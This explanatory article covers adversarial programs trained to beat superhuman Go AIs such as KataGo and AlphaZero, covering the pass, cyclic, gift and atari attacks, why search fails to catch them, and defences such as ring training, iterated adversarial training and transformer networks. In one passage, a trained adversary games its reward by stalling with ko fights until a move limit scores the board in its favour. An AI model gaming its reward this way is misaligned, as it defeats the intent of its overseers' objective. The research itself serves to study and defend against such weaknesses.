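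## How did weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs, and why did search not prevent it?

Ordinary opponents are unlikely to find a trap that almost never comes up in self-play. Wang and colleagues found two such traps in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it. In the pass attack, KataGo ends the game too early, but a few visits of search prevent this. The cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures a huge ring-shaped group, still won most games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

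### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can run KataGo's network on any position and read its outputs, but can't see its weights. Anyone with a working copy of a Go program has at least this much access. During a game, the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player. KataGo stays fixed throughout, so it can't learn from its defeats.

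The adversary trains much as KataGo did, but it plays against KataGo instead of itself. It learns only from positions where it is to move, because the goal is to exploit KataGo's moves rather than imitate them.

The adversary's search also differs from the search used in self-play, which chooses the opponent's moves in the same way as the program's own. Wang and colleagues' Adversarial MCTS follows the PUCT rule on the adversary's turns and samples a move from the victim's policy on the victim's turns. Suppose a trap fails against one reply and wins against all the others, and the victim's policy gives the correct reply a probability of 2%. The trap's minimax value is −1, but its expected value against this victim is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96.

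Drawing the victim's moves from its policy takes little compute, but it models a victim that doesn't search. A more accurate version runs the victim's search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, that would take about 2.5 million visits per move, so Wang and colleagues used the policy version for training and most matches.

The adversary starts with random weights and loses nearly every game at first. It can still learn because it shares KataGo's extra training targets, such as who owns each point at the end. Wang and colleagues also started it against easier opponents. For the cyclic attack, it first played early KataGo networks without search, then later ones, and finally the strongest reliably rated network of the time, with a search that grew in steps from 2 visits to 131,072. The adversary moved on when it had won more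 than half its games against the current opponent, or three quarters in the later stages. Its network is small and needs about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needs to evaluate a position.

Wang and colleagues would have hesitated to call the adversary's wins an attack if it had simply played better Go than KataGo. They were looking for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to an ordinary player whom KataGo beats.

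### The pass attack and the argument about scoring

*Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, describes the simpler of the two strategies. The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and leaves a few weak stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. It wins because those stones are still on the board when the game is scored.

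Against KataGo without search, this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training it took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its lead at about 135 points on average, even though it was one move away from losing by about 86 points.

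Many Go players were unimpressed. In the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several argued that KataGo had won these games by any human standard and lost only because the scoring program did not remove dead stones. Some praised KataGo for playing the way people want it to.

But KataGo had trained under the rules used in the match, and one of the researchers noted that its network receives the rule set as an input. KataGo would also have lost the sample games under every other area-scoring rule set it has ever supported. At least one critic checked the definitions and withdrew the objection.

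A stronger criticism is that the policy network is meant to suggest moves for the search, and people seldom use KataGo without search. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. It rose back to 88% when the adversary modelled KataGo's search exactly, but at 32 visits the attack stopped working. Search fixes this error easily because two passes end the game, so KataGo only has to look two moves ahead to find the true result.

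Wang and colleagues answered both objections by changing KataGo's code so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The patched program won about 46% of its games against the original, and the pass adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. However, the patch can force KataGo to play in a seki where it should pass. They then trained a new adversary against patched opponents, and it learned the cyclic attack.

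### A cyclic attack, move by move

*Game analysis*, another page on the project's website, follows a typical game with comments by Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team. KataGo, with 1,600 visits per move and the pass patch, plays Black against the adversary.

White's opening is poor. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning as Black at over 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human would have a large advantage in the same position.

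At move 20, White begins to build a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. The group is dead by normal standards. White plays close to the edges elsewhere, so Black comes to control most of the centre. Pelrine suspects this helps the attack, because KataGo often ignores moves in areas where it is already strong.

At move 74, White starts to use the "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounds Black's stones in the top left. Those black stones link up into a closed ring around the small white group, and White's stones outside the ring cut it off from Black's other groups.

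Until White plays move 189, Black can still save the ring and win by a wide margin. Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might find one of the saving moves, but KataGo plays elsewhere. After move 189 the ring can't escape. The game lasts another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

KataGo's estimates can also swing sharply near the end. In another game on the same page, KataGo used 4,096 visits and put its winning chances at 91% on move 248, below 1% on move 250 and above 99% on move 254. Its estimate fell below 1% again on move 266, returned to 99% on move 268 and dropped below 1% on move 272. The adversary, playing Black this time, captured KataGo's ring on move 273.

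### How often the attack worked

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, always with 600 visits per move, against KataGo at several search budgets:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original | No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Original | 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
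| Original | 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The adversary does as well against the original program as against the patched one, so it isn't exploiting a flaw in the patch. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move. A move at ten million visits takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The last two rows are less certain. With 50 games, the 95% confidence interval around 72% runs from roughly 58% to 83%, so chance could explain the drop from 82% but not the drop from 97%. Wang and colleagues also ran 1,024 search threads at once to finish the longest searches in reasonable time, which tends to make KataGo weaker than it would be with the same number of visits on one thread.

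These results put a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent would score against KataGo than against perfect play. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the adversary plays each colour equally often, perfect play by both sides would average 0, because any advantage from colour cancels out. A win rate of 97.3% gives an average of about 0.95, and 72% gives 0.44. The best possible opponent would score at least as well, apart from sampling error.

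The games are usually lopsided. In the sample at ten million visits on the project's *Cyclic attack* page, the adversary won six games by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to set up the ring, so it has little left if the capture fails. The attack also needs space, and the adversary won only on boards of at least 12×12.

Training this adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Most of that computation went into running KataGo's long searches. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

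The adversary doesn't depend on looking far ahead. It did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and further search did not help.

### People can beat the adversary and copy its strategy

Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the project's *Human games* page. He beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points in both games. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

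In these games, the adversary chose its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo. It might have done somewhat better with a model of each person, but Wang and colleagues doubt this would have changed much, because the attack did not transfer well even between some versions of KataGo.

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and used its strategy without computer help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another strong Go program, when each had 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

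Pelrine won even after giving that program nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer, describes the attack step by step. The player builds a small group inside the program's territory, lets the program surround it with a ring of stones, and loosely surrounds that ring. The player then fills the ring's liberties one by one. The program tends to play elsewhere instead of defending, even when the player seems too far behind to win the capturing race.

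Carrying out the attack still takes skill. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one player captured a large KataGo group but lost the game because they were too far behind on the rest of the board. The thread also includes a successful attack by hand against KataGo limited to 50 playouts.

### Other programs misjudge the same positions

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). One of the researchers points out in the comments on the explainer that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank among the best 250 or so. The adversary loses to beginners, so even this low win rate suggests a specific weakness.

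In the same comments, Wu reports that Leela Zero, ELF and a third program, MiniGo, all badly misjudged the rings when he ran them on test positions, so the low win rates don't mean that the other programs judge rings much better. The adversary had learned to exploit KataGo's habits in particular, and its search still predicted KataGo's moves when it played the other programs. A program with slightly different preferences may break up the ring by accident.

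People have since used the attack by hand against ELF, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. For Golaxy, another strong program, the evidence cited is a video in which it misjudges test positions, which is weaker evidence than a won game.

### Why the network misjudges a ring

In the games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before its group is captured, long after the last chance to save it.

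Wu's explanation starts with how a convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could learn to pass a running total from stone to stone. A stone that receives a count of 3 from its right and has one liberty of its own would pass 4 to its left.

This works for a group shaped like a line or a branching tree. In a ring, the count can come back to where it started and include the same liberties again. Suppose the ring has six liberties and the stones surrounding it have eight. If the two sides take turns filling each other's liberties, the ring runs out first. But a count that goes round twice gives the ring twelve liberties, so the group looks safe.

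KataGo's inputs mark groups with one, two or three liberties, but the network has to compute larger counts itself. That might help explain why it often detects the danger so late.

The explainer's author doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo solves simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that those problems have no large ring. When he edited positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement consistently disappeared. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, don't cause the misjudgement, probably because they appear in every game and fit within a few layers.

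Wu estimates that large rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, excluding groups that are already safe for other reasons. A counting method that fails only on rings would therefore rarely cause errors during training, so training would do little to correct it. In a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about defending Go programs, he adds that the network seems to apply little of what it learns from ordinary capturing races to races that involve rings.

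Wu is more than 70% confident that convolution and scarce data are the main reasons, but less confident that he has every detail right. The evidence for scarce data seems stronger. After KataGo began starting a few tenths of a percent of its training games from positions with rings, its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

The evidence on convolution is mixed. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one of the same depth that also contained transformer blocks, which let every point on the board exchange information directly with every other point. Both networks learned from the same million human games. The network with transformer blocks had a mean squared error of 1.07 in recognising rings, against 2.58 for the convolutional one. In tests based on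 24 of the cyclic adversary's games, the probability of a successful attack was 70% against the convolutional network and 24% against the one with transformer blocks.

A Go program built on transformers instead of convolutions is still vulnerable to the cyclic attack, according to the project's *Vision transformer* page. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause, though it may make rings of stones harder to learn.

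The errors also go in both directions. Players in the forum thread noticed that KataGo sometimes failed to kill the adversary's ring when it easily could have. This suggests that the network hasn't learned to judge rings at all, rather than that it has a general bias towards calling groups safe.

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that one position had a complete ring and the other a broken one. The best move and the safety of each group were the same in both. The activations (the numbers inside the network) were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board.

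The same channels also showed unusual differences when Wang and colleagues compared KataGo before and after it had trained on ring positions. As a check, they made a small change to a position whose ring was already broken, and the channels showed no unusual difference. This links the channels to the misjudgement but doesn't establish that they cause it. The two networks begin to diverge sharply around layer 21, so layer 26 may only reflect an earlier mistake.

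### Why search did not find the error

Suppose the ring is already lost, so the true value for KataGo is −1. If the value network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning, its estimate is +0.98. Almost every leaf contains the same ring, so the leaves share an error of about 1.98, which averaging doesn't remove. The search gets accurate values only from leaves at or just before the capture.

Those leaves are hard to reach, even if they are only a few moves away. If the capture depends on six particular moves, and the search gives each of them a tenth of the visits at that point, only one pass in a million reaches the capture. With eight such moves, only one in a hundred million does. The real shares vary a great deal, but a slightly longer line can require far more search.

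Once some search passes reach the capture, more visits go to the opponent's winning moves and the average value drops quickly. This may be why KataGo's estimate collapses so suddenly.

To see how much search KataGo needed, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that it had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each was KataGo's last chance to win. They then ran longer searches and checked which move came out on top:

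| Visits | Winning move | Losing move | Inconclusive move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move is typically a threat that the opponent has to answer, which delays the result without changing it. In six more positions, where the capture was only three moves away, KataGo found a winning move in five with 500,000 visits and in the sixth with 2.5 million.

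More search therefore helped in most of these positions. The only reversal was in one position, where KataGo chose a winning move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a winning one again at 250,000. A longer search did not replace a winning move with a losing one in any position. The error persists and an opponent exploits it, but these results give no sign that search makes it worse.

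But the test could easily have missed some cases of amplification. Wang and colleagues picked positions in which KataGo had already chosen a losing move at 1,600 visits, so the sample excludes any position where KataGo was right at 1,600 visits but would have been wrong with more.

The adversary's falling win rate also suggests that the flaw persists, but it doesn't cleanly measure how well KataGo judges rings, because the adversary predicts the moves of a KataGo that doesn't search, and those predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary lost nine, and in five of those it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When Wang and colleagues had the adversary simulate KataGo's search in these five positions, it found the right move in all of them, given enough simulated visits. If it had won those five games, its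 win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

KataGo may also escape without detecting the danger. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but failed to. In the other six, KataGo broke through or connected the ring to another group, usually with moves it might have played anyway to finish a game it was winning.

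A weaker network can be harder to beat for similar reasons. As training went on, the adversary won less often against one of KataGo's earliest networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that this network plays many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, and that some of them happen to save the ring.

The adversary also adapted to longer searches. For much of its training, it consistently beat KataGo without search but struggled against KataGo with 4,096 visits, because its traps were too short. It began to win against search once it learned to set longer traps. In 25 of its wins against a short search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. In 25 wins against ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

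Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move in each. That is around a hundred times as many as is typical in computer Go tournaments. KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions.

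## Have defences removed the weakness?

Search alone did not protect KataGo from the cyclic attack, so researchers have tried to change the network. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was already in use: David Wu had been starting some of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. The second was to train an attacker and a defender in turn, each against the other. The third was a new Go program with a transformer in place of the convolutional network. All three defended programs nearly always beat the original adversary, but each lost most of its games to a newly trained one at 4,096 visits or more.

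Like the original, the new adversaries learned by playing against a fixed victim. Most continued training from an earlier cyclic adversary instead of starting with random weights, so they only had to adapt a strategy that already worked.

Tseng and colleagues measure the computation used for an attack as a share of the computation used to train the victim. Repeating the victim's whole training would produce a program that wins half its games against it, so 100% is an obvious upper limit. The new attacks on KataGo used between 5% and 26%. Tseng and colleagues also ask whether a person of ordinary skill could have avoided the losing mistakes, and how quickly extra search corrects them.

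### Training KataGo on rings

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original attack. Go players online kept finding other configurations, and he added these too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate eventually fell to zero.

Wang and colleagues had already broken an early version of this defence. They continued training their adversary against the May 2023 network, which had trained on rings for five months. The adversary then won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. According to the project's page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the pass attack had been much easier to stop, with a manual patch.

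By December 2023, KataGo had trained on rings for more than twice as long. Tseng and colleagues spent several months training an adversary against successive KataGo networks. It won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that fewer shapes worked after the defence.

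Wu added positions from the new attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the same adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped to 3%.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary from May 2023 further, against the May 2024 network, using the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor. KataGo's own training had used about 41,500 such days by then. The resulting adversary builds a bigger, more oblong ring, and it won 75% of games against the network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training because games against long searches needed a lot of computation.

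This adversary also beat the December 2023 network more often than the adversary trained specifically against that network, winning 35% of games compared with 27% at 65,536 visits. The December network was therefore more vulnerable than the earlier test had suggested. An adversary's win rate depends partly on which variant it happens to find, so a low win rate is weak evidence of a good defence.

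### The gift attack

To look for weaknesses that don't involve rings, Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, starting from an early version of the original that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits; they estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 64. Its training took about 6% as much computation as the network's.

The attack relies on a sequence that Go players call "sending two, returning one". KataGo adds a stone to one of its own, and the adversary captures both. KataGo would normally capture the capturing stone in return, but here that would repeat the board position from before KataGo added its stone, which the superko rule forbids. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo loses.

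KataGo had been trained under superko, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. The gift would not have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal. *Positional adversarial training*, the project's page on these attacks, calls the mistake inexplicable.

The gift attack loses its effect faster than the cyclic attack as KataGo searches more, probably because the forbidden recapture comes only two moves after the gift. KataGo's search tree applies the rules exactly, so a moderately long search can discover that the recapture isn't available. In the original cyclic attack, the capture came six to eight moves after the last chance to save the ring. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* similarly suggests that the attack delays the disaster just long enough for the network to miss it without search.

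The weakness may be older than the December network. According to Wu, earlier KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, although this adversary seems specialised in steering the December network into them. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

Training the gift adversary also exposed a problem with its reward. The adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached a 900-move limit, when the training program scored the board as it stood. This could have given it wins in games it would have lost if play had continued. Tseng and colleagues therefore scored every such game as a loss of −1, and the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. Ordinary losses could still score lower than that, normally down to −1.35, because KataGo's utility also counts points. The adversary stopped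 stalling when the researchers lowered the value of an unfinished game to −1.6.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on people finding attacks and writing down positions. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate this, starting with the 2022 KataGo network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim until it beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so it saw far more attacks than KataGo did in its main training run.

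Learning to beat a known adversary took relatively little computation. Over nine rounds, the victim's training took 282 processor-days and the adversary's took 5,114, about 18 times as many. In the first round, the victim's win rate levelled off after 14 days, but it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries play badly by ordinary standards.

The final victim beat all eight adversaries from earlier rounds. The ninth adversary, which the victim had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

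All nine adversaries used rings, but they varied the stones inside. Some rings contained a small living group and others a very large one. In later rounds, the inner group often included one or more kos, and the last adversary tended to use a small diamond. The usual defence is to capture the inner group before losing the ring. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against the others, but the victim had to learn many of the variants separately.

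Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary that had no access to the earlier rounds. It started from the same early version as the gift adversary, yet it found a cyclic attack too. At 512 visits it won 81% of games against the final victim, after less than 5% as much training computation as the victim had.

The atari attack gets its name from the many stones it leaves in atari, meaning that the opponent could capture them on the next move. The victim's ring includes bamboo joints, each made of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. A joint is normally safe, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can connect through the other. Near the end, the adversary threatens to split a joint. The victim connects it and loses the whole ring, when it could have captured one of the stones in atari instead.

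More search nearly eliminates this attack. The project's page *Iterated adversarial training* reports that the adversary's win rate falls from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The win rate of another cyclic adversary, which passes for its first few moves, falls from 91% to 5% over the same range.

The final victim was also weaker in ordinary play. The original 2022 network won 66% of its games against it when each used 4,096 visits. Training on attack games may not be the only cause, since Tseng and colleagues also simplified KataGo's self-play, for instance by leaving out handicap games.

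### Replacing the convolutional network

Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's suspicion that convolution is a main cause of the weakness by training a 16-layer transformer entirely on its own self-play games.

The transformer was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computation. *Vision transformer* estimates that at 32,768 visits the transformer plays at the level of the best humans, and describes it as just short of superhuman. The transformer won two of its three games against professionals.

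Without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer had received only 563 processor-days of training, less than the original adversary, and Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would be safe.

Combining convolution with transformer layers has given more encouraging results. *ResTNet* (2024) presented such a network as a defence against adversarial attacks, and Ju and colleagues later turned the work into a broader study of board games. The network alternates two convolutional blocks with one transformer block. In both studies, the cyclic adversary won about a third as often against this network as against a purely convolutional one.

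This test was easier than the one Tseng and colleagues set, because Ju and colleagues started every game from an opening that already contained a ring and did not retrain the old adversary. Their result is good evidence that the mixed network evaluates these rings better, but KataGo's networks also did well against old adversaries and then lost to new ones.

The mixed network was also better at ladders, in which one player chases a group across the board in a zigzag. Ju and colleagues froze each trained network and added a small output that learned to predict whether the group would escape. Its accuracy was 59% with the convolutional network and 80% with the mixed one. The transformer blocks therefore seem to help with long patterns in general, but they work best combined with convolution. On a 9×9 board, a network with only transformer blocks won 40% of its games against a set of KataGo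 networks, while the mixed network won 61%.

### Does search help more after training?

The table gives the win rates that Tseng and colleagues reported for the adversaries. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary, including the earlier versions it started from, with the computation used to train its victim.

| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative cost |
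|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Passing at the start | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
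| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's adversary took more compute to train than the transformer did, mainly because the total includes the original adversary's training. Retraining that adversary took about 410 processor-days, less than training the transformer.

A defended KataGo needs much less search to reach the same level of safety. The undefended network lost 72% of games at ten million visits, while the defended May 2024 network lost 56% at 65,536 visits.

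It is less clear whether each increase in search also helps more. Against the best cyclic attacks, it seems to help about as much as it did before the defences. Converting the win rates to Elo makes them easier to compare, because a fall from 97% to 90% is a larger change in relative strength than a fall from 57% to 50%. Against the undefended network, every sixteenfold increase in visits lowered the original adversary's rating by about 160 points on average. The same increase lowered the retrained adversaries' ratings by about 280 points against the December 2023 network, 150 against the May 2024 network and 120 against the victim of the nine rounds.

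The atari attack, by contrast, lost about 800 points when visits rose only eightfold. Training seems to have made some new attacks depend on short traps that search can find, without removing the longer traps. Some of the difference may come from the adversaries' training, since the atari adversary never practised against an opponent using more than 512 visits.

For comparison with ordinary play, Tseng and colleagues measured how much search each victim needed to beat a copy of itself limited to 512 visits. The victims needed even more search to beat the strongest adversaries, although those adversaries are weak players.

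### Self-play and the untested alternatives

Convolution is not the sole cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same misjudgements, so training can settle on a way of judging groups that works in nearly all of those games.

Some evidence suggests that self-play does not fully explain the weakness either. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues tested had learned only from human games, yet the cyclic adversary usually beat it. Large rings are probably rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples could explain both failures. In the nine-round experiment, the victim played nearly a fifth of its games against a very different opponent but still failed against the next variant.

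In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu adds an example of how a rule learned from ordinary groups can fail on rings. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't keep a group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But a group that loops back on itself can live with two eyes that look false by this test. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon, and it confuses people at first too.

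People usually understand the exception after a few examples. Wu thinks networks need to train on many more, and the number of possible cases is enormous. A capturing race can depend on each group's liberties, the liberties they share, the size of their eyes, any kos between them, and sometimes a third or fourth group. Training on rings can cover most combinations and still leave some that an adversary could find. If Wu is right, a wider range of opponents would help mainly by supplying more of these cases.

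Tseng and colleagues suggest several approaches that they did not test:

- **Population training** keeps many different strategies and trains new ones against a mixture of them. A strategy like the cyclic attack might then appear during training, and the others would have to learn to answer it.
- **Equilibrium methods** aim for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. One of them, DeepNash, learned to play Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree about 10^175 times larger than Go's. An exact equilibrium strategy would have zero exploitability, but a network that only approximates one could still misjudge rare positions.
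- **Defences that learn during play** update the victim while the adversary is still looking for a weakness. In all the experiments above, the adversary could practise against a victim that never changed.

A faster method of finding attacks would also help, because the victim could train against many more attacks. In the nine-round experiment, nearly all the computation went into finding new ones. One candidate for a faster method is latent adversarial training, which alters the numbers inside the network directly instead of searching for real positions that cause mistakes.

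I find defences that learn during play the most interesting of these, because KataGo has learned to stop every attack that Wu added to its training. They would be hard to make learn fast enough, though, because the original ring positions took hundreds of millions of training steps to have a large effect, and an attacker might need to win only a few games.

### KataGo's networks since 2024

Wu says in the same interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on every such position.

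KataGo has changed a great deal since the last of these attacks. Larger convolutional networks appeared in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not test them because their attack software would have needed more work. KataGo released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026, and the main training run began switching its self-play to transformers in late August. A transformer has since replaced a 40-block convolutional network from April as the strongest confidently rated network. In September the developers reported that training problems were probably holding the transformers back, so these networks may still improve.

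The May 2024 network appears to be the latest with a published attack trained specifically against it. Newer networks may well evaluate rings more accurately, given the results from mixed networks and the additional training. But Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost to a retrained adversary, so the 2026 networks' change of architecture is not enough reason to think they are safe.

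## Do the same faults appear in other games and other uses of search?

Researchers have also found serious blind spots in other programs like KataGo, including copies of AlphaZero, the chess program Leela Chess Zero, and even programs that play tic-tac-toe without losing. In most of these cases, more search either corrects the error or at least doesn't make the move worse. The clearest examples of search amplifying errors come from language models that use a learned scorer to choose among their own answers.

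### A trained opponent for AlphaZero

Around the time of the KataGo attack, a team at DeepMind trained an opponent against its own copies of AlphaZero (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022, *Approximate Exploitability*). If one player never changes, finding the opponent that gains the most against it, called a best response, is an ordinary learning problem. The team trained its opponent to approximate a best response, using much the same method as the KataGo attack. Against a random player, the trained opponent gained at least 95% as much as a perfect best response in most games small enough for an exact calculation.

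Two versions of AlphaZero played Go with 800 simulations per move. One learned its values from final results, as usual, and the other learned them partly from its own estimates 25 steps later. The second version won about 77% of the games between them, yet the trained opponent beat it in roughly 40% of games and beat the first version in only 20%. It is hard to tell from a single comparison whether the training labels caused this difference, but a developer who looked only at the match between the two versions would have picked the more exploitable one.

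*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against a trained best response, though each result comes from one training run.

The 20% and 40% figures underestimated the weakness. When the DeepMind team trained the opponent against AlphaZero with 1 simulation, then 10, and so on up to 800, the opponent's win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the paper's chart as showing win rates of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that this AlphaZero, at 800 visits, plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

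An early version of *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes an exploit that sounds a lot like the pass attack on KataGo. The opponent plays on until the board is almost full, both sides pass, and the scoring program counts dead stones that human players would have removed. AlphaZero predicts a win until the game ends. The published version doesn't describe how the opponent wins.

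The KataGo team at first treated the two exploits as distinct, partly because the example board in the early version doesn't seem to show a captured ring. A missing ring would distinguish this exploit from the cyclic attack but not from the pass attack. The opponent in the published version may have found a different exploit, since the researchers trained it separately. Without that opponent's game records, the result is good evidence that AlphaZero's design has exploitable errors, but weak evidence that they resemble KataGo's errors with rings.

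The early exploit worked at every search budget the team tried, whereas 32 visits were enough to stop the pass attack on KataGo. The difference may come from the policy prior. AlphaZero's network gave passing a very low prior, so the search hardly explored it until the end of the game. The value network then scored the position after a pass at 1.0, a certain win. In one case the search lowered this estimate to 0.23, on a scale where a loss is 0, but it had already given passing so many visits that AlphaZero passed anyway. This counts as persistence because more search was moving the estimate in the right direction.

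The same early version also included an attack on AlphaZero at chess. The opponent beat a network from early in training but none of the later ones. This is weak evidence of how robust the later networks were, because an opponent that never wins has almost nothing to learn from.

### One or two extra stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for errors without playing whole games. They took positions from real games and added one stone, or one stone of each colour, where they should make no difference. To check this, they had a strong KataGo network with 800 simulations evaluate the position before and after, and required its estimated chance of winning to change by no more than 10 percentage points. An attack on a game succeeded if the target program handled some position in it correctly but made a large mistake after the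 stones were added.

In one example, Black can capture a large white group, and KataGo with 50 simulations finds the move. With two irrelevant stones added elsewhere, KataGo saves four of its own stones instead and lets the white group live.

The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which Lan and colleagues found such a mistake by KataGo. Here, a value counts as wrong if it is off by at least 50 percentage points, and a move counts as wrong if it loses at least that much.

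| Simulations | Wrong value, one stone | Wrong value, two stones | Wrong move, one stone | Wrong move, two stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

The rise from 84% to 100% in the fourth column amounts to only three games, so it is weak evidence of amplification. The attack also searched for new positions at each simulation budget, so the result doesn't show that extra simulations turned a correct move into a wrong one. A program with 5 simulations may handle more of the original positions correctly, which gives the attack more positions to try. The attack gets harder beyond 10 simulations, and at 50 the one-stone version finds wrong moves in only four games.

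Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network sees the recent moves as well as the board, and the added stones make it look as if KataGo had just chosen a pointless move. They also note that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

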